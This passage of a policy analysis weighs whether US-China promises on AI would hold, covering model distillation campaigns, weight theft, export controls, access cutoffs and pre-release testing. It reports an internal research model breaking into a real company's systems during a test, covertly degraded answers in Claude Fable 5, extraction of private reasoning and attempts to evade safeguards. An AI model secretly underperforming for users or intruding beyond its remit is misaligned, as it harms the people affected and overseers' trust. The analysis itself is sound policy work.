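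Private companies also have a more central role than they did in 2015. The Chinese army could order its own hackers to stop then, although contractors were harder to control. The most capable American AI models belong to companies, which may know about an incident before their government does. Before the September talks, the United States floated a proposal to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Responding to American proposals in general, CCTV asked whether the United States should not first investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits. That is a fair question, because a government cannot promise much about systems it does not oversee. The Center for American Progress answers that the United States has already restricted some American models, and that Illinois will require independent audits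 from 2028.

Some of the companies want their governments to go further. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the United States to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, though neither has formally paused.

Finally, Obama wanted a rule in 2015 and pressed a reluctant Xi to accept it, whereas Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails to AI because he wants to preserve American leadership. At the 2026 summit, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). American pressure probably did much to reduce Chinese hacking before the 2015 agreement, and it is hard to see who would apply similar pressure for an AI rule that the United States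 does not want. Trump's position is less of an obstacle to an incident channel, which does not restrict what American companies build.

### What experts want next

American experts disagree mainly about how much each country should give up in the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser degree, American capabilities. Triolo suggests red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft.

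Center for American Progress wanted the governments to begin discussing how to slow the development of the most advanced AI. It proposed five immediate steps:

- opening an emergency line
- defining a genuine security threat
- setting up a working group
- publishing research on how to control AI
- issuing a joint statement by the presidents

The United States and China have since announced the line but have not published a definition. The dialogue could do the working group's job.

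MacCarthy and Schonander consider such goals too ambitious for now. They want technical experts to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action, because each country would adopt a safety measure for its own benefit, not as a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. McGuire would also leave out export controls, although he favors tightening them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

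The Chinese experts quoted by aisafetychina also tend to prefer narrow cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on AI accidents, and better communication about incidents. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would build on the nuclear statement. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines within those systems and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. Such an agreement could help with the general who depends on a machine's warning.

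Cai wants the talks to focus on high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and she wants developing countries to take part. She warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or the movement of researchers. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argues that only the United States and China have the resources to lead an international effort. In its assessment of the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". None of these views is official Chinese policy.

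The modest proposals are the most likely to last, but like other promises that are easy to keep, they would do little to stop a government from taking a risk it considered worthwhile. Publishing safety research is one of the more practical ideas. Each country could see what the other had published, though not what it had withheld, and the Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not reciprocate.

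### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Other governments are seeking broader commitments. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

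Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a Manchester Compact for 2027, when Britain will lead the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is still only a proposal, so neither the United States nor China has joined. Both belong to the G20, which adopted the ban on commercial hacking soon after Obama and Xi agreed to it. This time, Britain would be asking the G20 to act before the two rivals had agreed on terms.

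## Would a promise not to extract a rival's models hold?

A promise not to extract a rival's models would probably not hold, though the reasons differ for distillation and theft of model weights. American companies can often tell when a Chinese competitor is distilling their models on a large scale, but the US government has been reluctant to punish it. A laboratory might not notice for months that someone had copied its weights, and an intelligence service would gain a great deal from them.

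### What Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the company was accusing seven laboratories, including those three, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

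| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
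| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure | |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods, but the pace clearly increased. DeepSeek's rate in July was more than 860,000 exchanges a day, several times the total Anthropic had reported for DeepSeek's entire first campaign. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to match the February total for all three laboratories in less than a week. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

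SenseTime used a different method. It bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

### How the company recognized the campaigns

Anthropic traced the activity using internet addresses, payment details, the technical data attached to each request, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, and Anthropic traced some of the accounts to particular researchers. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff.

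The timing makes the MiniMax case especially convincing. Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, whereas ordinary customers would have switched at different times.

This is good evidence about companies. But unlike Mandiant in its report on Unit 61398, Anthropic described its data without publishing it, so outsiders can check less of it. The laboratories also share suppliers. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists professors, students and hobbyists among the other customers of this gray market. Anthropic could therefore be right that a laboratory was distilling Claude but wrong about how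 much.

OpenAI had a similar experience. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026 and targeted its models' private reasoning, the working a model writes for itself before it answers. OpenAI blamed part of the operation on people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

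### The September advisory

The US government made its own accusation in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

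Some of the agencies' details are careless. They date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied from includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025. DeepSeek also first released R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list existed, though the agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. These mistakes don't refute the general accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI support with their own observations, but China could use them to dispute a formal complaint.

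### China's reply and the dispute over distillation

China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In a longer response, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It also offered "constructive and professional discussions".

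The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies accept it as a legitimate technique. They object to false accounts and to companies using Claude in a country where Anthropic does not sell it. An American company that distills a Chinese model released for anyone to use is not doing the same thing.

The charge of double standards has more force when it concerns the data American companies used to train their own models. Johnson (2026) noted in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that media organizations and artists are suing several of these companies for using their work without permission or payment. The companies deny that they needed permission. An American negotiator would have trouble arguing that all training on other people's material is theft, and would do better to object only to deception.

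It is less clear how much distillation has improved Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But the report also describes state investment and subsidized computing power. Anthropic favors export controls on chips and has cited distillation as an argument for them, so it has a reason to emphasize how much the Chinese laboratories gained.

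The amount of copied data is a poor guide to its effect, because developers use it late in training, when a small amount can have a large effect. Ten billion tokens copied from American models would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3. But in January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved the reasoning of several smaller models with about 800,000 examples prepared using R1, which is fewer than the number of exchanges Alibaba had with Claude on an average day.

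OpenAI tested how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's private reasoning. It trained one copy of a model on the complete reasoning and another on the summaries and answers that customers see. The first copy generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. The result explains why the laboratories wanted the reasoning, but doesn't show how good their models would have been without it.

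Zhipu's latest model is evidence that distillation is not the whole explanation. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that an American developer found the model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. But Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview, which it never released to the public. Zhipu must have reached that level through its own work or by distilling other models, and Anthropic did see Zhipu target another American company's best model for distillation.

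Whether China would keep such a promise depends partly on how much its companies rely on distillation. If distillation is a minor shortcut, they could stop without losing much. If it is the core of their strategy, as the American agencies believe, they would be giving up their main way of keeping pace and would be much less likely to comply.

### Does awareness amount to support?

The 2015 agreement covered intellectual property theft that a government conducts or "knowingly" supports in order to help its companies. Investigators could rarely prove that a hacking operation had a commercial purpose. With distillation the purpose is obvious, because the company that collects a rival model's answers uses them to train its own product.

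Distillation is harder to call theft. OpenAI wrote that the operators had sent requests and found ways to make the model reveal more than it should, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. The model's private reasoning resembles a trade secret because OpenAI deliberately withholds it, but the company sells ordinary answers to anyone who pays. A customer who uses those answers to train a competitor has broken the terms of sale.

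The government's role is harder still to establish. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but they give no evidence for this. Even if they are right, the government may not have supported the campaigns. A ministry could learn of Alibaba's campaign from an intelligence report without doing anything to help it, such as giving Alibaba computing time to train on the harvested answers.

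The difficult case is a ministry that learns of the campaign and does nothing. In the ordinary meaning of "support", awareness alone does not qualify. The 2015 text did not require either government to prevent theft, and the two presidents accepted that neither could answer for everyone in his country. One could still argue that China's silence is a form of permission, because it supervises its AI companies closely and could presumably order them to stop. General subsidies would not count as support either, unless officials knew that the money would pay for distillation.

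Some of Anthropic's evidence also suggests that officials did not know the details. Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. The requests included work on a case management system for a city's police and surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. Chinese security officials are very unlikely to have approved sending this material to an American company.

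Since September 2026, though, China can no longer claim to be unaware of the accusations, because the advisory named the companies and many of the models, and the commerce ministry responded to it. A future promise could set duties that begin when one side formally notifies the other, so that neither has to prove what the other's officials knew beforehand.

### A draft clause

A clause along these lines would be easier to apply than the 2015 wording:

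> 1. Neither government will take the weights of an AI model from a developer in the other country without permission, for any purpose, or knowingly support anyone who does.
>
> 2. Neither government will use false identities or stolen credentials to collect the outputs of the other country's models for training, or knowingly support anyone who does.
>
> 3. If a government receives evidence from the other that a company on its own territory has done either of these things, it will investigate and report within 60 days what action it has taken. If it does not respond, it will count as knowingly supporting any further extraction by that company.
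>
> 4. These rules do not cover publicly available outputs, or weights that the developer has released.

**Weight theft by a state service.** If an intelligence service broke into an American laboratory and copied the weights of an unreleased model, it would violate the first rule whatever it wanted the model for. The 2015 wording would have allowed the theft if the service meant to use the model only for spying. Distinguishing by purpose makes little sense for weights, because an army and a company can run copies of the same file. But dropping the distinction would require both countries' intelligence services to give up a target they probably consider legitimate.

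In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. Those files were not model weights, but an employee could take weights in the same way. The 2015 US-China agreement covered only theft by computer, and it is debatable whether that includes an employee who downloads files he is allowed to see.

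**Mass distillation through false accounts.** Alibaba's campaign, as Anthropic describes it, plainly falls under the second rule. China would break its promise only if it had supported the campaign or if it ignored a complaint. The United States could send the account records and wait 60 days for a response. China might fine the company, show that the accounts belonged to someone else, or say nothing. American officials would know which it had done, an advantage the ransomware talks of 2021 also had.

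China could also report that it had investigated and found nothing, and the United States would have no way to check. Anthropic would have to decide how much of its evidence to hand over, because the details would show the laboratories how it had caught them. The rule would cover SenseTime's purchases only if the company knew that the sellers had used false identities to obtain the conversations.

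When a customer trains a model on output from ordinary paid use, the draft leaves the matter to the customer's contract with the provider. For example, an American software company might pay for a Chinese coding assistant under its own name, then two years later train a small model on all its old code, including thousands of lines the assistant wrote. The provider's terms may forbid this, but the company hid nothing and did not buy the service to copy it. A broader rule would require someone to find out what the company was planning when it opened the account.

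People post chatbots' answers on forums and put AI-written code in public collections. A Chinese laboratory that gathers text from the web will pick up many of Claude's replies, and its model may even introduce itself as Claude. Training on published outputs is not a violation, and the fourth rule would help prevent a false alarm. The rule would also shorten the American complaint, because the models that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot of distilling include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

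### Distillation and weight theft compared

The seven features that help a promise last give different results for the two practices.

| Feature | Mass distillation | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, recognizable rule | Yes, if limited to false identities | Yes, if purpose is irrelevant |
| Low cost of compliance | Doubtful | No |
| Breach visible to victim | Usually | Rarely |
| Penalty ready in advance | Possible, but withheld so far | Partly |
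| Government control over actors | Partly | Mostly |
| Valued wider relationship | Yes, but uncertain | Yes, but uncertain |
| Channel for complaints | Could work | Of little use |

Distillation is one of the few breaches that the victim can watch as it happens, since every request arrives on the victim's own computers. But seeing the breach is of little use if no penalty follows. If American companies traced nine campaigns in ten but Washington was willing to end the deal over only one in nine of those, a cheater would lose the deal over only one campaign in ten.

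Companies can reduce the temptation to extract their models without help from diplomats. OpenAI has been banning thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, according to 新智元. In its internal tests, attempts to extract private reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Real attackers will try methods that OpenAI did not test, and some switch to other models. Zhipu gave up on distilling the cyber abilities of Claude Fable when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and its employees turned to two other models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

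The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, to make the copied material less useful. A company can impose this penalty without proving that a government was involved. But if it suspects the wrong customer, it would be selling an honest user worse answers without telling them.

A promise not to steal weights is less likely to hold than a promise not to distill. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 400 gigabytes, roughly the amount that the Boyusec hackers took from Siemens. A laboratory can limit or monitor transfers of that size, but a single failure would give a thief the whole model, whereas a distiller has to keep sending requests for weeks. The thief could then remove the model's safeguards. If an intelligence service used the stolen model only on its own machines, there would also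 be no product that anyone could recognize as a copy.

The gain from stealing a rival's model is limited because a large model takes many advanced chips to run and loses value as newer models appear. The first theft would still be extremely tempting, and the need for newer models would give the thief a reason to steal again. A complaints channel would help as little against model theft as against other espionage.

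### The penalties available in 2026

The United States has discussed penalties for distillation since the spring but had applied few by late 2026. In April, the government promised to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts what American suppliers can sell them. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Zhou (2026) confirmed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the administration had still not listed any company over distillation by mid-October.

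The list might not stop distillation. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025 and, if Anthropic is right, was distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. But the United States had listed Zhipu for helping to modernize China's military, so the company had no reason to think that leaving Claude alone would get it removed. A listing that the government offered to lift when the distillation stopped would better test whether listing a company can stop it from distilling.

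Congress has several proposals before it:

- H.R. 8283, which Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is aimed at foreign companies that copy American models. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.
- The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members proposed in October, contains voluntary guidance for American companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write it, and would first have to define a distillation attack, according to Johnson.
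- The House Homeland Security Committee recommended in November that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

The missing definition is also a problem for diplomacy, because the United States can hardly hold China to a narrow rule before deciding what the rule forbids.

OpenAI has asked Congress for a new law and tighter export controls. The controls could work against a promise. Having fewer chips would limit how much a Chinese company could train on harvested answers, as Anthropic argues, but it would also make shortcuts such as extraction more valuable to the company. Sanctions on a single company are easier to connect to its conduct than export controls are. Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States, so it has more to lose from sanctions than a startup that sells mainly in China.

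The legal tools against stealing model weights are older and better suited to the offense. Prosecutors can charge hackers and insiders under computer intrusion and trade secret laws, and President Obama created a sanctions power in 2015 to punish hacking. These tools help only after someone has discovered the theft.

### What would probably happen

A promise that banned paid use or training on published outputs would break down quickly, because companies in both countries would violate it without meaning to, and each government could accuse the other whenever it wanted to. If the promise left these practices out, as the draft does, they would cause few disputes between governments.

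A promise against mass distillation would probably not hold on the terms available in late 2026. The Chinese government could keep its own agencies out of the practice without giving up much, but Chinese companies would continue as long as American models were better and the threat of punishment was weak. American companies would probably report new campaigns within months. The promise would be more likely to hold if the United States prepared a specific penalty and offered to withhold it, as it did with sanctions in 2015. Chinese companies would then most likely run fewer campaigns using false accounts and buy more of other people's conversations with the models. If the number of campaigns fell, it would be hard to separate the effect of the promise from that of better defenses. If Chinese laboratories also stopped distilling the American models that were easiest to copy, that would suggest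 the promise had some effect.

A promise not to steal weights would be easier to sign, because neither government would expect to be caught soon if it broke the promise. It would probably last only until one of their intelligence services had a good opportunity to take a model it badly wanted. The other side might not find out for months, if at all, so even several years without an accusation would be weak evidence of restraint. The promise would not reduce the security that laboratories need.

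## Would promises about who may use a model hold?

The United States and China could probably keep a promise to deny dangerous AI abilities to criminals and terrorists, at least in part, because those groups threaten both countries. A promise not to publish the weights of very capable models would last only while both governments wanted to keep such models at home anyway. A promise not to cut off a rival's users would probably fail in the first serious dispute.

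### Who can use advanced models now

The leading American companies sell access to their best models but keep the weights private, and they turn away Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking requests from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies outside China that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. China has not approved Claude either, according to Quartz (2026).

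Many Chinese engineers use Claude anyway, often at their employers' expense. They go through resellers, who hold accounts in permitted countries and forward their customers' requests. If an engineer in Hangzhou sends a question through a reseller's server in Singapore, Anthropic sees a customer in Singapore. Laboratories that distill American models use some of the same resellers.

In March 2026 Anthropic began using hidden code in its programming tool, Claude Code, as an experiment to catch unauthorized resellers. Users found the code, and in July a Chinese government database carried a warning about a "backdoor" that sent users' location and identity data abroad without their consent. Anthropic called the code an anti-abuse measure and removed it, but Alibaba told its employees to stop using the tool. A promise to control who uses a model would require companies to identify their customers,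 and this episode shows how easily a rival can take such checks for spying.

Anthropic restricts Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organizations. Even allies can disagree about who should get access. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* reports that American officials objected when Anthropic gave access to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that they alleged had ties to China.

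Chinese companies more often publish their weights. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley in 2026 because it came so close to the best American models.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or with certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters.

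Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, describe how the commerce ministry would treat the different ways of supplying a model abroad.

| Export | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Not covered |
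| New open release of a restricted technology | Near-automatic license |
| Restricted model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic license |
| Restricted model installed locally abroad in other cases | License required |
| AI technology for generating malicious code | Banned |

The ministry said it wanted to keep dangerous tools from "non-state actors", but the draft mainly regulates whether technology leaves China, not who uses it. A foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through its website. This exemption makes some sense, because the company that runs the website can refuse requests and close accounts. The near-automatic license for open releases is harder to justify, because an open release gives the technology to everyone and leaves the company no control over it.

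China probably wants to keep the foreign users its open models have won. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that Chinese companies had warned regulators tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad.

The draft does give the government a way to control its companies. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies even before the final rules take effect, and to name the recipient, the country and the intended use. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). But an open release has no particular recipient, so officials learn little from its registration about who will use the model.

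### Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists

Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising subject for cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that the two countries can work on it without broad trust because both are potential targets. He also warns of "safety arbitrage", in which criminals choose whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions. Each government therefore needs the other to comply.

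Keeping these promises would mostly burden companies and their honest customers. To investigate misuse, Anthropic keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, for 30 days. The company writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers", and that many users find the model's safeguards too broad. A security engineer whom the model refuses to help may switch to a less careful competitor.

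Outsiders can test part of this promise with false accounts, but a successful attack by a criminal would not prove that a government had broken it. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around its safeguards). Some criminals will therefore get help from American and Chinese models even if both governments keep the promise.

A promise that criminals will never use a model would produce constant false alarms. It would be better to promise specific steps, such as checking the identity of anyone who wants to use a model's strongest hacking abilities, and closing an account within two days of a justified warning. Kyle Chan also proposes that the governments share examples of attempted misuse, which would help companies recognize the same methods.

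The two governments would also have to avoid arguing about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, but China still treats the group as a threat. The governments could avoid that dispute by listing forbidden acts instead of forbidden people. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable uses of AI in cyberspace.

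Either government could order its large developers to comply, but resellers are harder to control because they can operate from third countries and reopen under new names. China could close many of the resellers on its territory, but its engineers rely on them for access to American models, so it has a reason to let them operate.

The closest precedent is joint action against cybercriminals. Russia arrested members of the REvil gang at American request in 2022 because the two governments' interests briefly overlapped. But states also tolerate criminals who are useful to them. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service with protecting and paying criminals who broke into Yahoo, including one already wanted in the United States. Washington has made similar complaints about contractors for China's Ministry of State Security.

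The objection is strong for hacking, because a gang can choose to rob only foreigners. A government that values such a gang might ignore the gang's use of AI, or answer a complaint by saying it could not find the suspects. The objection is much weaker for biological weapons. An epidemic could spread to the country that sheltered the people who started it, so no government can safely treat them as an asset.

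A promise about criminals also leaves out the most capable hackers, who work for governments. Extending it to them would add little, because outsiders could not detect a violation. An intelligence service that runs a model on its own computers needs no account, and no company or rival sees its questions. If it later breaks into a foreign ministry, investigators may find the malicious program but cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that China already worries about Mythos, a closed American model that it cannot examine. An American promise not to use the model for spying would do little to reassure China.

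### Withholding the weights of dangerous models

Publishing a model's weights is easier to observe than anything the cyber agreements prohibited. The developer usually announces the release, and the rival can download the files and test them the same day. This leaves no doubt about who published them and little chance of a false alarm.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. If a government orders a company to remove the files a few days after release, thousands of people may already have copies, and some will have retrained the model to ignore its safeguards. Removing the original files will not affect those copies. Weights can also be published without the company's permission. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

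Visibility is not enough to deter a release, because the injured country may not want to end the deal in response. Ending it would invite more releases and would not undo the first. Suppose, in the repeated-game model, that false alarms ended the deal once in a hundred years and the future was weighted as in the baseline case. If a release ended the deal nine times in ten, a government would comply unless the release was worth more to it than about seven years of the deal's benefits. If a release ended the deal only one time in five, that limit would fall to about a year and a half.

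A government may also sincerely want to keep a promise now but have good reason to break it later, which is known as a commitment problem. A company that falls behind can give its model away to win users from the leader's paid service. Its government may agree to restraint while the company is doing well, then find that publishing the model is the best way to keep competing. The rival can foresee this and will doubt the promise from the start.

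A promise to withhold model weights would mainly burden Chinese companies, because the best American models are already closed. As in 2015, the United States would be promising mainly to continue what it was doing. The burden on China may be shrinking, though. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, one option was to keep the most capable future models inside China. If China did that, a promise to withhold their weights would be easy to keep but would change little.

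The governments would also need to agree on a danger level. Parameter counts are easy to check but a poor measure, because a small model trained specifically for hacking could do more harm than a general one ten times its size. A company could also stop at 1.9 trillion parameters to stay below a limit of 2 trillion. Tests of what a model can do would be more relevant, but other developers can improve a model after its release, so one that passes in March may be over the limit by June.

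### Not cutting off a rival's users

The American order of 12 June 2026 against foreign use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly a government can end access. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and covered even the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought the examples it had seen were minor. *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (TechNews, 2026) relays a report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (CNA, 2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable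 Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining them.

The United States would give up more than China under this promise, because it controls the models that foreigners most fear losing. China has less power over users of its open models, since they can keep running the weights they already downloaded. Publishing weights is in this respect the most reliable way for a developer to promise access. A rule against publishing them would leave more people dependent on services a government could switch off.

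The word "lawful" would also limit whom the promise protected. Claude is not available in China, so few people there have lawful access to lose. The promise would mainly protect Chinese citizens abroad, such as an engineer in Canada who could use Fable until the June order. To protect users inside China, the United States would have to make private companies sell to them, which it has shown no interest in doing.

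Users notice a complete cutoff within minutes, but secretly degraded answers are much harder to detect. Anthropic designed Fable 5, at its release, to give weaker help with developing advanced AI without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that users learned of this from one paragraph in a 319-page document the company published. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, it apologized and said it would make them visible. The limits applied to everyone, but a company could use the same method against one country.

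A government that suspected this could send identical tasks from accounts in two countries and compare the results. If a model normally solved 80% of the tasks but only 70% for the rival's users, about 300 attempts from each country would usually reveal the difference. If the rate fell only to 78%, the test would need about 6,500 attempts from each. Even if the test found a difference, the cause might be an unrelated change to the service, or a measure against distillation that affected honest users by mistake.

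### Predictions

A promise to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists would probably last as long as the two governments kept talking. Both would try to block help with biological weapons, because neither gains from cheating there. The promise would work less well against hacking, because criminals could still use stolen accounts and downloaded models. China would probably act on some American warnings, especially when the suspects had also robbed Chinese victims. A crisis over Taiwan could end this cooperation even if neither side had broken the promise, just as the invasion of Ukraine ended American cooperation with Russia.

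The two governments are unlikely to promise to withhold model weights while China makes open releases so easy. If they did, the promise would more likely end with a public release than with secret cheating. A company that had fallen behind might persuade its government to let it publish, or a developer in a third country might release an equally capable model, leaving both rivals little reason to hold back. The promise would be more likely to hold if the governments renewed it every few months with an updated danger level.

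A general promise not to cut off or secretly degrade a rival's access would probably fail first. The United States would insist on a national security exception and use it the next time a new model alarmed officials. A narrower promise to give notice of a cutoff and tell users when a model is limiting its answers would be more likely to hold because it would require smaller sacrifices. Companies would probably disclose these limits more reliably than governments would give notice of cutoffs, since secret limits anger customers at home as well as abroad.

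## Would promises to test models and report dangers hold?

The United States and China would probably keep a promise to test AI models before release, because developers already have reasons to test. They would be less likely to keep a promise to report alarming results truthfully, and they would probably break a promise to hold back a dangerous model once it offered a large advantage. Each government would warn the other of some accidents, mainly those the other was likely to discover anyway.

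### What a rival could see

An evaluation commitment can combine four promises: to run agreed tests before release, to report the results truthfully, to hold back a model that fails, and to warn the other side of serious incidents. A rival without inspectors could see only part of what each promise covers.

| Promise | What a rival could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Run agreed tests before release | A published test report | Skipped or careless tests, and models the developer never releases |
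| Report the results truthfully | Results it can repeat on the released model | Results from versions without safeguards |
| Hold back a model that fails | A public release | Use inside a company or government |
| Warn of serious incidents | Damage in its own country | Incidents that no victim noticed |

A developer might report that its new model failed 48 of 50 hacking exercises. A rival government could open an account and repeat the exercises, but the public version would refuse most of them. Anthropic explains that developers run such tests without the usual safeguards, to learn what the model itself can do. The rival could therefore confirm that the model refuses to hack, but not that it is unable to. If the developer published the weights, the rival could remove the safeguards and repeat the exercises. This promise would be easier to check for China's open-weight models than for the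 best American ones.

Models that stay inside a company are even harder to check. In July 2026 Anthropic revealed that an internal research model had broken into a real company's systems during a test. Anthropic later described the model as roughly equal to Mythos 5. Without that disclosure, a foreign government would have had little chance of learning what the model could do. An intelligence service that trained its own model could keep even the model's existence secret.

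### How companies kept earlier promises

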